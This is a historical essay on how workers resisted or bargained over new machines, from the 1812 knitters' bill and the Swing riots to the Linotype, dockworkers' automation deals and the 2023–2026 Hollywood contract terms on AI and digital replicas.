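### The Framework-knitters Bill

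The Nottinghamshire knitters therefore had recent defeats to learn from when they turned to Parliament in February 1812. Gravener Henson led them, and their United Committee of Framework-knitters collected more than 10,000 signatures. Henson was hopeful, writing that they had "only Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with". He meant the followers of the economist Adam Smith, whose principles he believed the whole country hated.

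The committee's bill was "for preventing frauds and abuses" in the trade and in the payment of its workers. One part regulated the terms on which hosiers employed knitters, and the other prohibited an article that the knitters considered fraudulent and badly made. The bill regulated use rather than banning the wide frame, and it largely matched the demands that the frame-breakers had been making for a year.

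A committee of MPs examined the knitters' case, and for a while the bill seemed to have a chance. In April two men in Nottingham shot and wounded William Trentham, a hosier who had reportedly cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. In June Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, warned the Home Secretary that the Luddites were using the fear of assassination against their employers. Randall thinks that this continuing disorder helped the hosiers. The Commons "emasculated" the bill, in Randall's word, before sending it to the Lords.

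The Lords rejected what remained of the bill in an afternoon, on 24 July. The speeches, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012), were all hostile, although the speakers praised the bill's good intentions. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that if the law fixed a minimum wage, masters would dismiss their workers whenever trade was slack instead of keeping them on for less. He also opposed the product ban, pointing out that the article was in great demand at home and abroad. He said Parliament might as well forbid worsted and thread stockings on the theory that everyone would then wear silk.

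Lauderdale's second argument was good, because protecting the knitters would have meant that customers who could not afford a fully shaped stocking went without. A law requiring sellers to label cut-ups would have addressed the knitters' complaint about deception with less harm to the poor.

The other speakers objected to the whole idea of regulating trade. The prime minister, the Earl of Liverpool, said commerce did best when legislators left it alone, and that Britain owed its lead in manufacturing to machinery. Lord Holland thought meddling laws had destroyed industries and left the workers destitute in countries he had seen. Viscount Sidmouth, the new Home Secretary, hoped nobody would ever send the Lords such a bill again. The Lords agreed to consider this one in three months' time, the usual way of killing a bill.

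The knitters asked for less than the croppers had, and did so peacefully and in the proper form, yet peers still responded by defending machinery. A campaign that asks only for a rule on use cannot count on its opponents to distinguish between that and a ban on machines. A bill without the product ban might have done better, since Lauderdale would have lost his best argument, but his colleagues' objections applied equally to the rest of the bill.

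### The Spitalfields Acts

A wage law was operating in Spitalfields, a few miles away, while the Lords were warning against such laws. The silk weavers there had fought their masters over pay throughout the 1760s, cutting silk from the looms and wounding people who tried to stop them. In 1773 Parliament gave the aldermen of London and the Middlesex magistrates the power to set journeymen's wages. Masters who paid more or less than the set rate faced a penalty, as did weavers who accepted such pay. No weaver could have more than two apprentices. Parliament extended the system to mixed silk fabrics in 1792 and to women in 1811. In practice, masters and weavers could negotiate a list of prices and take it to the magistrates for approval.

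The Victoria County History's *Industries* (1911), in its account of Middlesex silk-weaving, calls the effect of these Acts "disastrous". When demand fell, masters could not cut wages, so they stopped giving out work. More than 4,000 looms stood idle in 1793, and in 1816 the secretary of a relief meeting reported that two-thirds of the weavers had no work. The masters complained in 1823 that they had to pay good and bad weavers the same. The magistrates had also ordered them to pay as much for silk made by machine as for silk made by hand, which left them little reason to buy a machine. Nearly all London weavers were still using the kind of loom that French refugees had brought over in the seventeenth century. The equal-pay order regulated the use of machines, but it affected the masters much as a ban on new machines would have.

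The Acts also displaced work, because they covered only London and Middlesex. A manufacturer could pay lower wages by moving the work to Macclesfield, Norwich, Manchester or Paisley. The economist J. R. McCulloch, a fierce critic of the Acts, joked that these towns owed Parliament a debt.

The weavers wanted to keep the Acts, and more than 11,000 people signed a petition against repeal. The family history society Berks FHS describes the half-century under the Acts as a long period of settled work. Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2016) notes that wages did not fall to starvation levels across the trade, as they had before. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824, but Spitalfields weavers were still asking for wage regulation to return in the 1840s and 1850s.

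The case against the Acts is weaker than it looks. The slumps of 1793 and 1816 had other causes, including a fashion for cotton and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and unemployment continued after repeal. By the Victoria County History's own figures, between 4,000 and 5,000 looms stood idle in bad times around 1831, about as many as in 1793. The trade had almost gone from Spitalfields by the 1860s, but this does not show that the Acts had been protecting the weavers, because Parliament had also lifted the ban on foreign silks in 1826. The Acts most likely kept up the pay of weavers who had work, did some harm to those who didn't, and encouraged the trade to spread to places where it would probably have gone eventually.

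The two clearest successes so far, in 1727 and 1773, both followed serious riots. These workers used violence as well as asking for rules, and ministers seem to have been more willing to grant rules when they were frightened. Fear alone was not enough in 1812, when the knitters failed to get the rules they asked for.

### Why the Factory Acts succeeded

In 1833 Parliament regulated how employers ran their machines, which it had refused to do for the croppers, weavers and knitters. The 1833 Factory Act applied to most textile mills that used steam or water power. It banned these mills, except silk mills, from employing children under nine, and limited children under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 hours a week. No one under 18 could work more than 12 hours a day or at night.

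The campaign behind the Act was much broader than Henson's. Mill workers in the north had formed short-time committees to demand a ten-hour day. Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent, gave them a public cause in 1830 with a letter to the *Leeds Mercury* that compared child labour in Bradford's worsted mills to slavery. Radicals, evangelical Christians and Tory landowners who disliked the new manufacturers joined in. A few manufacturers did too, notably John Fielden, a cotton spinner. Other manufacturers may have supported the Act out of self-interest. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that it favoured large steam-powered mills over rural water mills, which needed long hours to make up for the days when the river ran low.

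The campaigners also had better evidence. In 1832 Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, chaired a committee that heard workers describe beatings, injuries and days of 14 hours or more. Employers objected that Sadler had published only one side of the case and persuaded the Commons to ask for a royal commission. The commissioners visited the mill towns and criticised Sadler's evidence, but they made the case for a law by confirming that children were working the same hours as adults and that this often damaged their health permanently.

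Asking for limits only on children's work avoided the objection that had defeated the other campaigns. The 1806 committee and the Lords of 1812 had argued that Parliament must not interfere in bargains between free people. The commissioners accepted this for adults, but said that children were not free agents, because their parents or employers made the bargain for them. MPs could therefore vote for the Act without giving up their belief in free trade. Many workers also hoped that limiting children's hours would shorten their own. Adult spinners depended on child assistants, so they expected that a mill would have to stop when the children went home. The government anticipated this, and the 1833 Act let employers use children in relays, one set after another, while the adults kept working. The short-time committees regarded the Act as a defeat.

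Sympathy for child workers could get a law passed, but it could not make employers obey. Parliament limited the hours of pauper apprentices in 1802 and of all children in cotton mills in 1819, and mill owners largely ignored both Acts because enforcement depended on local magistrates and on people willing to inform against an employer. The 1833 Act created four full-time inspectors, paid by the government, who could enter any working mill, question people in it and impose fines. Although they were too few to watch thousands of mills, they were the first enforcers in this history who did not answer to local people, and their regular reports showed Parliament where the law was failing.

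Compliance was patchy at first. England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so inspectors often relied on a doctor's guess at a child's age, and magistrates who owned mills or knew the owners tended to set low fines. Even so, the Victoria County History reports a sharp fall in child employment, in Wiltshire as elsewhere. By 1839 only 130 children under 13 worked in Wiltshire's mills. The county's woollen mills alone had employed a little over 3,000 people the year before.

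The Act was not the only cause of that. The depression after 1826 had already cut the hours of Wiltshire's mill children, and by 1833 many employers there said they did not like to employ children under nine. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that new machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour in textiles before the Act, and that the law sped up the decline.

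The campaign for ten hours continued, and in 1844 Parliament brought women under the 12-hour limit. Fielden, by then an MP, got the Ten Hours Act through Parliament in 1847. It limited women and young people under 18 to ten hours a day from May 1848. The timing was lucky because many Tory landowners were angry with the manufacturers over the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. A slump had also already put many mills on short hours, so the employers' warnings of ruin had less force.

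Some employers then evaded the Act by staggering the hours of women and young people across a long day, which made it almost impossible for an inspector to prove how long any one person had worked. In 1850 a court ruled that this was legal. Parliament passed a compromise the same year that allowed an extra half-hour on weekdays but fixed when women and young people had to start and stop. An inspector could now prove a violation by finding them at work after six or seven in the evening. In 1853 Parliament applied the same hours to children. Although no Act limited men's hours, most men in the textile trades got a shorter day as well, because few mills could run without these other workers.

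## Where did resistance delay machines, and who paid for the delay?

Some workers kept machines out for years without help from Parliament, contrary to the common belief that machine-breaking always failed. Hobsbawm traced that belief to the government's rapid defeat of the Luddites. He accepted that rioters could never have stopped industrial capitalism as a whole, but thought they did better on a smaller scale than most historians had recognized.

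Machine-breakers succeeded partly by deterring employers. An eighteenth-century master knew that an intolerable demand could cost him his machinery as well as a few weeks' profit. In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether owners on the Tyne and Wear could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines, and he said he thought not. Hobsbawm concluded that before national trade unions, riot worked at least as well as any other method for weavers, seamen and coal miners. That conclusion is hard to test because wage cuts that never happened leave little evidence.

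### Delays in the cloth trade

Hobsbawm's main example of a delayed machine comes from Wiltshire, where the shearmen attacked mills and clothiers' property in 1802. They failed at Staverton, where the clothier John Jones brought shearing frames into a new six-floor factory during the strike and armed guards stopped the attackers from doing more than breaking windows. But many other mills stopped using the machines, and Griffin found that only the keenest innovators adopted gig mills or shearing frames over the next several years. In 1816 petitioners wrote that Trowbridge had had neither machine in wartime, but "sad to relate it is now Increasing Every Day". The war with France had ended in 1815, so the delay in Trowbridge may have lasted about thirteen years.

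Workers in the West Country also held back the machines that prepared and spun wool. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies from being widely used until the late 1780s. In Lancashire, people burned the first jennies in 1768–69 but soon grudgingly accepted them, because the growing cotton industry employed the workers the machines displaced. Scribbling engines, which combed out the fleece before spinning, also met more resistance in the West Country. In Yorkshire, scribbling was one of several jobs that journeymen did in a small clothier's workshop, so the engine threatened only part of their work. In the West Country it was a separate trade, and scribblers there were still fighting the engine in the 1790s.

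Employers' doubts may explain some of these delays. Hobsbawm pointed out that new machines rarely paid for themselves at once, and that most owners bought them mainly to avoid being undercut by rivals who already had them. Owners with such doubts were easier to deter. Hobsbawm admitted that nobody can say how much of the success was due to the workers and how much to reluctant employers, though he credited the workers with taking the initiative.

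### The Swing riots

The longest and best-documented delay was on farms. Labourers threshed grain by hand, separating it from its husks with a flail, a stick that swung from a handle. The work lasted most of the winter and provided up to half of a labourer's income in those months. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as prices fell and the machines became more reliable. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) estimate that a horse-powered machine multiplied each worker's output by five and a water-powered one by ten.

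Labourers in East Anglia broke threshing machines in 1816 and again in 1822. A much larger rising began in Kent in August 1830. In the Elham Valley a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers warned local farmers to stop using their machines, and on 24 August about two dozen men began destroying the machines of those who refused. The magistrates did not meet to discuss the attacks until 22 September. The court then sentenced the first machine-breakers to four days in gaol, although the law allowed seven years' transportation, and labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as vindication.

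By late November riots had spread across much of southern and eastern England. Threatening letters signed "Swing" gave the movement its name. Rioters demanded the removal of machines, higher wages and better poor relief, and some wanted lower tithes, the payments farmers made to the clergy. In their 1969 book on the riots, Hobsbawm and the historian George Rudé counted 1,475 incidents. In *Captain Swing*, a retrospect on that book, Randall (2009) reports that local historians have since found 3,283, including 539 cases of threshing-machine breaking and 1,292 of arson.

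The government eventually sent troops and set up special courts. The authorities hanged 19 people, transported about 500 and imprisoned more than 600 across all the counties. Many farmers had raised wages during the riots, but some cut them again within weeks. On 4 December road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the magistrates to complain that their parish had already broken its agreement.

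### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians have also blamed the riots on bad harvests, Irish immigration, the poor relief system and news of revolution in France. In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued that others had greatly exaggerated the role of fear of machinery.

Caprettini and Voth tested this by working out where the machines were. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, mostly notices of farms for sale or lease, covering 466 parishes. They added machines listed in official surveys of farming. The probability of a riot in 1830–32 was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine, compared with 13.6 per cent in parishes without one.

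This difference does not prove that machines caused riots. Farms that suited the machine might have had discontented workers for other reasons, or farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was hard to grow on England's heavy clays, so farmers there had a reason not to buy machines that was unrelated to their workers' mood. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and they had fewer riots. The two kinds of parish had similar population densities and spending on the poor, and similar levels of unrest before 1830.

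The soil test is good evidence that the machines caused some of the riots, but it does not reliably show how many. It implies that each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of the gap to machines missing from their data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. The check on earlier unrest is also limited, since the newspapers yielded fewer than 700 incidents over seventy years for almost 10,000 parishes.

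Threshing machines seem to have provoked the most unrest where labourers were already poor and had nowhere else to go. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and unrest was only a third as strong, probably because workers could leave for other jobs. Griffin notes that many places had used the machines for decades without collective protest.

### Did the riots keep the machines out?

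Even if machines caused the Swing riots, the riots may not have stopped the machines. Hobsbawm and Rudé believed they did, and that no other machine-breaking movement of the century, including the Luddites, was as effective.

Griffin found that in many districts threshing machines were not in general use again until the start of the 1840s. Many farmers tried to repair or replace their machines after the riots, and arsonists burned their property in the following months and years. Later attacks on threshing machines were rare because so few were left. This is Griffin's judgement from local records, not a count of machines before and after the riots.

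In a policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2018) wrote that farmers in riot areas subsequently avoided new machines of all kinds. They also found that after 1830, but not before, people took out more patents the further they lived from the riots. According to the abstract of a working paper of the same title, the slowdown lasted decades. Their 2020 article does not repeat either finding, so neither should carry much weight. The patent result could also reflect regional differences, since the riots were concentrated in the farming south and east while industry was growing quickly in the north.

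Some farmers were glad to lose their machines. At Hindon in Wiltshire, the magistrates' clerk reported that farmers had left theirs outside for the crowd to destroy. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, rebuked magistrates who had advised farmers to give the machines up. The radical journalist William Cobbett had defended machinery in 1816, but after the riots he argued that threshing machines were hardly profitable and that it was better to employ men with flails than to leave them half-fed and doing useless work. Farmers paid for poor relief through local rates, so they helped pay to support any labourer whom a machine put out of work.

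Doubts about profit cannot be the whole explanation, because the farmers who replaced their machines evidently wanted them. Rioting alone was not enough either, since threshing machines became considerably more common in East Anglia between the riots of 1816 and those of 1822. The most likely difference after 1830 was arson on a scale the authorities could not prevent. One person could start a fire, and although soldiers could defend a large cloth mill, they could not guard every barn and haystack in southern England.

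### The riots and the Reform Act

The rioters may also have helped to change Parliament. In March 1831 the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to reform elections, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, called a general election to win a larger majority. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) studied whether nearby riots affected how England's 244 constituencies voted.

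Aidt and Franck found that each additional riot within ten kilometres of a constituency raised the share of its seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect. Places that later saw riots had not favoured reformers in the 1830 election, most of which took place before the riots started. This suggests that voters who had seen the violence firsthand supported a limited reform to prevent something worse. Reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent at the next election. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, although the 5.2 points in their main calculation are closer to two-fifths.

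Aidt and Franck's later study of the Commons vote of March 1831, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (2019), found that violent unrest in towns had some influence on sitting MPs but rural unrest did not. This is compatible with their earlier result, which concerns voters, many of whom lived in small market towns surrounded by the riots. But together the two results make it hard to say that the Swing rioters won reform.

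The labourers themselves gained little. The Great Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the English population, but farm labourers still had no vote. Two years later the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law intended to make relief harder to get, though better relief had been one of the rioters' demands.

### Machine-breaking in revolutionary France

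In his Saylor Academy article, Horn argues that French machine-breakers achieved far more than English ones. In July 1789, while crowds in Paris attacked the Bastille, a few hundred woollen workers from Darnétal crossed into the industrial suburb of Rouen, where several hundred others joined them. They wrecked hundreds of spinning jennies and carding machines, all English or modelled on English designs, before the city militia killed five people. Crowds returned several times up to October. Local officials reported that the rioters destroyed nearly 100,000 livres' worth of investment and more than fifteen months' work in a single day.

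The rioters' grievances went beyond machines. Bread was scarce and political authority was collapsing, and fewer than 30 per cent of the 182 people arrested for machine-breaking that summer worked in textiles. Horn thinks the attacks were effective because of this connection with revolution. He argues that French owners could no longer rely on the state to protect them, and that the Terror of 1793–94 made them even less willing to take risks. As a result, machines and factories did not spread widely until the Consulate, Napoleon's first government, which began in 1799.

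A rival explanation is that machines were a worse investment in France. The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that the jenny was very profitable in England because wages were high, but would hardly have been profitable in France. This could explain why France had fewer machines to begin with. It explains the sudden halt less well, because Horn shows that the French were building English-style machines at record rates just before the riots.

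War and economic disorder are stronger alternative explanations for the delay in France. A trade treaty with Britain in 1786 had already brought on an industrial recession. Machine-breaking stopped after 1791, and Horn himself says that there were few openings for new machinery in the years that followed. France went to war in 1792. Even the recovery under the Consulate could have come from the new government's restoration of order or from the wartime shortage of workers, which gave owners a reason to buy machines. Fear of rioters is a plausible explanation for the first two or three years of delay, but a much less plausible one for the rest. A better test would compare French towns that had riots with similar towns that did not.

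It is also unclear how much the delay harmed France. *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review of Horn's book of the same name, reports his argument that machine-breaking led the state to intervene, and that the different route to industry France then took was better than historians have recognised.

Horn's other claim, that machine-breaking in England only sped up mechanisation, fits the evidence badly. Somerset spinners, Wiltshire shearmen and the Swing rioters all delayed machines even though the government was willing to use troops. The punishments after Swing were the harshest, yet farmers did not bring back the threshing machines. Horn is probably right that owners' confidence in protection mattered, but that confidence depended on the kind of property as well as on the government. An English mill owner could expect soldiers to help, while an English farmer with a barn full of straw was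 nearly as exposed as a manufacturer in Rouen.

### Did the regions that resisted lose their trade?

Resistance can move a business elsewhere, as it did when Heathcoat took his lace-making from Loughborough to Devon. It is harder to establish whether resistance ruined whole regions. The West of England resisted jennies and scribbling engines for longer than the north did, and in the nineteenth century Yorkshire came to produce much more cloth than the West of England.

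The clearest evidence of lost trade comes from within the West, where Wiltshire lost business to Gloucestershire's gig mills in the 1790s. The two counties made similar cloth, so the gig mill is a likely cause. But Wiltshire's woollen mills were still running in the late 1830s.

The comparison with Yorkshire is much less convincing, because Yorkshire workers resisted machines too. The croppers of the West Riding fought gig mills and shearing frames as hard as anyone in England, and their region still did better. If resistance mattered, it was probably in the earlier stages of preparing and spinning wool, where Yorkshire workers gave way sooner. Yorkshire also had cheap coal and concentrated more on cheaper cloths, which had a growing market. Comparing the two regions cannot easily separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of resistance.

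Norwich and the rest of East Anglia seem a stronger case, though the evidence is limited. Hobsbawm says only that people supposed fear of the Norwich weavers kept machines out of the city. Griffin writes that by 1816 competition from Yorkshire, with its machines and larger capital, had put the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia almost completely out of work, but describes this as a long-term decline.

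In some of the regions that resisted machines longest, the decline of the local trade may have caused the resistance rather than resulted from it. People in a declining trade have more reason to resist a machine, since they are less likely to find another job. Lancashire workers gave up their fight against the jenny because a growing industry offered them other work, and threshing machines provoked less unrest near manufacturing towns.

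Farm work was less likely to move elsewhere. A farmer in Kent could not send wheat to Yorkshire for threshing, and until 1846 the Corn Laws restricted competition from foreign grain. The cost of keeping out threshing machines therefore fell mostly on farmers and landowners, and perhaps on people who bought bread, rather than on labourers through lost jobs. This may be one reason the delay lasted as long as it did.

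### What was the delay worth to the workers?

A ten-year delay could cover most of a middle-aged worker's remaining working life. A Canterbury landowner quoted by Caprettini and Voth said that his parish had no threshing machines and that at least fifteen men could find work in its barns until May. If the riots kept machines out of such a parish for ten winters, they preserved about 150 winters of work. For a man with no other job, each of those winters meant up to twice the income he would have had without the work.

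Without hand threshing, some men would still have had winter work. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment in 1834 of 7.6 per cent in places where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures look too low, since their own table gives an average winter rate of 12.8 per cent, and they may instead measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Either way, the gap is a modest two percentage points or so, although rioters had by then destroyed many of the machines. Some of the wages that men lost went to other poor people, the women and boys whom farmers hired to feed the machines.

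Very few people suffered to win the delay. Most of the labourers who kept their winter work were not among those the courts hanged or sent to Australia, and some who benefited had taken no part in the riots.

The shearmen's delay came at an unlucky time. They kept the machines out of Trowbridge during the war, when the army was taking many men out of the labour market. The machines arrived after 1815, as nearly a third of a million former soldiers came home to look for work. A shearman who was 50 in 1802 had probably gained by the delay, but a boy who entered the trade a few years later, encouraged by its apparent safety, may have been worse off than if the machines had come at once and he had learned another trade.

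Writing for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that governments should consider providing welfare and alternative work instead of slowing technology down. Their research gives this some support, since they found a weaker link between machines and unrest in parishes with more generous poor relief. But they did not compare the cost of such help with the cost of delay, and the labourers of 1830 had little chance of getting help by asking. Some got a little help after the riots, when landowners began setting aside plots for farm workers to rent. Griffin, drawing on the historian Jeremy Burchardt, dates the effective start of the allotment movement to the end of 1830.

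## What have unions won by bargaining over how machines are used?

By the end of the nineteenth century some skilled workers had permanent unions with strike funds, which the knitters and croppers had lacked. These unions mostly stopped trying to keep machines out and bargained instead over who would work them and who would get the savings.

### The typographers and the Linotype

Until the 1880s, compositors set newspapers by hand, picking out metal letters and sorting them back into their case after printing. Early typesetting machines sped up the picking but not the sorting. According to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, a moderately skilled man could set three times as much type on one of these machines as a very fast hand compositor, but the machines were profitable only if boys or women did the sorting for low wages. The London Society of Compositors refused to allow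 this, so London printers rarely used the machines, while a number of provincial newspapers, where union rules were weaker, did. The London rule restricted who could do the work, but it kept the machines out almost as well as a ban would have.

The Linotype, which a New York newspaper first used in 1886, made the sorting unnecessary. The operator typed at a keyboard, and the machine cast each line of text as a new piece of metal that the printer later melted down. One operator could replace several hand compositors. The International Typographical Union, which organised printers in the United States and Canada, decided not to oppose the machine but demanded that only trained printers operate it, at rates its local unions would negotiate.

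The union had a strong position because it had organised most big-city newspapers, and a publisher who missed a day's edition could not sell it later. Publishers could have tried hiring typists for less, but compositors made better operators because they already knew how to punctuate, correct and lay out a page. Most large newspapers accepted the union's terms.

The machine still spread quickly. The economist George Barnett reported in *Machinery and Labor* that the union's count for January 1904 was 7,129 typesetting and typecasting machines in the areas of 625 local unions. Of these, 6,375 were Linotypes.

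Many hand compositors lost their jobs in the mid-1890s, when the machines arrived during a depression. The union's membership fell from about 31,000 in 1894 to 28,000 in 1897, then rose to about 46,000 by 1904. Membership is an imperfect guide to employment, because a union can also grow by recruiting. But cheaper typesetting led to thicker newspapers and more printing of every kind, and operators generally earned at least as much as hand compositors had. It is hard to say whether good terms or a growing trade helped the typographers more.

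Printers lost their claim to the machine when computers arrived. From the 1960s publishers began to replace the Linotype with photographic and then digital typesetting. Reporters could type their articles straight into the system, so typesetting was no longer a separate job that printers could claim. In 1962–63 the New York printers' local shut the city's newspapers for 114 days, partly over automation. In 1974 it let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate freely in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The deal protected those printers well, but the newspapers did not have to replace them when they retired. At the end of 1986 the union merged into the Communications Workers of America.

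### The musicians' recording ban

By 1942, American musicians had lost much of their work to recordings. Sound films had put cinema orchestras out of business, and bars and radio stations could play records instead of hiring a band. On 1 August the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, told its members to stop making records. Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022) puts the membership at about 136,000.

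The ban covered one use of the technology. Musicians could still play on the radio, in clubs and at concerts. Petrillo also exempted records made for the armed forces (DownBeat, 2024). The union's terms, set out in February 1943, were that manufacturers pay a fixed royalty on each record, which the union would distribute to unemployed musicians (Local 802 AFM, *The Silence Was Deafening*). The record companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled, and asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back to work.

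The companies had prepared for a stoppage by stockpiling recordings. They also tried to record in Cuba and Mexico but failed, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which now administers the royalties. Some musicians found more work in live radio because broadcasters could not get new records. Decca settled in September 1943, and smaller companies soon followed.

Only the two largest companies, RCA and Columbia, still held out. In the summer of 1944 the government began lifting its wartime limits on shellac, the material used for records. WorldHistory.us explains that RCA and Columbia feared Decca would flood the market and take their customers, and they gave in that November. Competition had destroyed the Nottingham hosiers' price agreements, but in the record industry it helped the union, because only companies that signed could make records.

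The government also failed to end the ban. Petrillo defied an order from the War Labor Board and turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt. In *The Musicians and Petrillo*, Leiter (1953) subtitled the chapter on the ban "Roosevelt Couldn't End That One".

The companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record. Jacobin, which regards the ban as a victory, reports that more than 600 labels signed and that the fund paid musicians to give free public concerts. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls Petrillo the "enemy" of recording musicians. These musicians lost millions of dollars in wages during the strike, and the royalties went to the fund instead of to those who had played on the records. The two accounts are compatible, because the ban moved money from musicians who made records to musicians who had lost work to records. In 1958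 recording musicians in Los Angeles formed a rival union, partly because of this grievance.

The ban did not cover most singers, because they did not belong to the musicians' union, so the companies recorded Frank Sinatra and others with choirs instead of bands. This helped singers overtake the big bands in popularity, although the bands were also losing players to the army. Listeners had less new music to buy. When the film *Casablanca* made "As Time Goes By" popular again, no singer could record it with a band, and the Victor label reissued a 1931 version.

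Petrillo's methods also provoked Congress. In 1946 it passed the Lea Act, which restricted the union's power to make broadcasters hire more musicians than they needed, though Leiter traces that law to a separate dispute over broadcasts from a music camp at Interlochen, Michigan. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 then stopped employers from paying royalties into a fund that a union ran alone. The musicians refused to record again for most of 1948 and got their royalty back, but an independent trustee controlled the money instead of the union.

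### Dockworkers on two coasts

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States had rules that limited the weight of a sling load and set a minimum size for work gangs. Other rules required them to unload and restack cargo that truck drivers had already stacked. The rules protected jobs and spared the men exhausting work. Shipping companies wanted to abolish the rules and bring in machinery.

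Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), offered to give up the union's work rules in exchange for concessions. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that Bridges and other leaders thought "guerrilla warfare" could hold off new methods for only so long before a showdown. The union's demands included guaranteed weekly pay, better pensions and a promise that machines would not force anybody out of the industry. Its members worked every major port on the West Coast, so the companies could not easily send a ship elsewhere.

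The two sides signed the deal on 18 October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) begins with what the employers gained, an end to restrictions on sling loads, repeated handling and gang sizes. In return, the employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years. The money paid for earlier retirement and a weekly earnings guarantee for fully registered men, whom the employers also agreed not to lay off. The stated purpose of these benefits, quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, was to protect workers "against the impact of the machines".

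At first the guarantee cost the employers nothing extra, because trade grew so fast in the 1960s, helped by the Vietnam War, that there was plenty of work. In 1966 the union shared out the unspent money among its members. The companies gained much more, because productivity rose far faster than they had expected when they agreed the price. Bridges probably sold the rules for too little, though they were still worth something when he did. Over the following decades, shipping containers cut the number of dockworkers, mostly through retirement, while those who remained became some of the best-paid manual workers in the country.

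The ILWU made a similar trade in 2008, when it let employers automate whole terminals. *PMA-ILWU Contract*, a fact sheet from the employers' Pacific Maritime Association, cites a study which found that paid union hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. But an automated terminal can take cargo, and therefore hours, from other terminals, so this does not show that automation created work. A 2022 report for the union by Economic Roundtable, a research group, estimated that two automated terminals had eliminated more than 500 full-time jobs a year. Each figure came from one side of the dispute, and a fair test would measure total hours across the port for the same amount of cargo.

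The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, also traded smaller gangs for guaranteed income in the 1960s, but it has since taken a harder line on automation. In October 2024 about 45,000 of its members struck for three days and won a wage rise of about 62 per cent over six years. They then threatened to strike again over automation, and Donald Trump, the president-elect, publicly took their side. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, which works without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes, but only on agreed staffing terms.

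The Atlantic union's contract is the closest any union in this history has come to a capability ban, but it is a moratorium because it expires in September 2030. The union won it because rerouting half a continent's trade would be very expensive for importers. It is too early to measure the effect on jobs. The Pacific union's method gave employers a reason to keep the bargain, whereas the Atlantic union will need to threaten a strike each time its contract ends.

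### What Hollywood writers and actors won in 2023

Hollywood writers went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July. The writers stayed out for 148 days, according to Rutgers. Both groups objected to their pay from streaming services, but AI became one of the hardest issues to settle.

The writers' contract with the studios allows AI, despite the misleading headline of Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* (2023), which reprinted the writers' summary of the deal. A writer may use AI with the company's consent, but the company may not require it. A company that gives a writer AI-generated text must disclose that, and it cannot treat the text as an original story to reduce the writer's credit or fee. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the writers kept the right to challenge the use of their scripts to train AI, but the studios did not agree to stop.

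The actors' deal centred on digital replicas, which *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, defines as digital copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Under the 2023 contract, a producer generally needs an actor's consent to make a replica and to use it in new scenes, and has to pay for that use. To use a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that resembles no real person, the producer only has to notify the union and bargain with it. According to DLA Piper, 78.33 per cent of the actors who voted approved the deal.

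Video game actors had to strike longer for similar protection, settling in July 2025 after 11 months (Kim, 2025, *SAG-AFTRA Scores Big Win Against AI in Gaming Industry Battle*).

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 film and television negotiations were calm. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, wrote that a walkout never seemed likely. More than 90 per cent of the actors who voted approved the deal, though only about 19 per cent of those eligible voted. The unions still had a concession to offer, because the studios wanted contracts lasting four years instead of three. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the actors agreed only once the employers had made the extra year worthwhile.

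The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the new AI terms. The 2023 contract let producers use an actor's replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent, but they will need consent for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027. A producer who uses a replica that the actor already owns must now pay at least the union's day rate. Previously, the producer and actor could agree on any sum.

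Producers also cannot use an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused the work. This may prove to be the most important of the new terms. Actors have bargaining power because filming stops when they strike, and without this term a studio with a library of replicas could keep filming.

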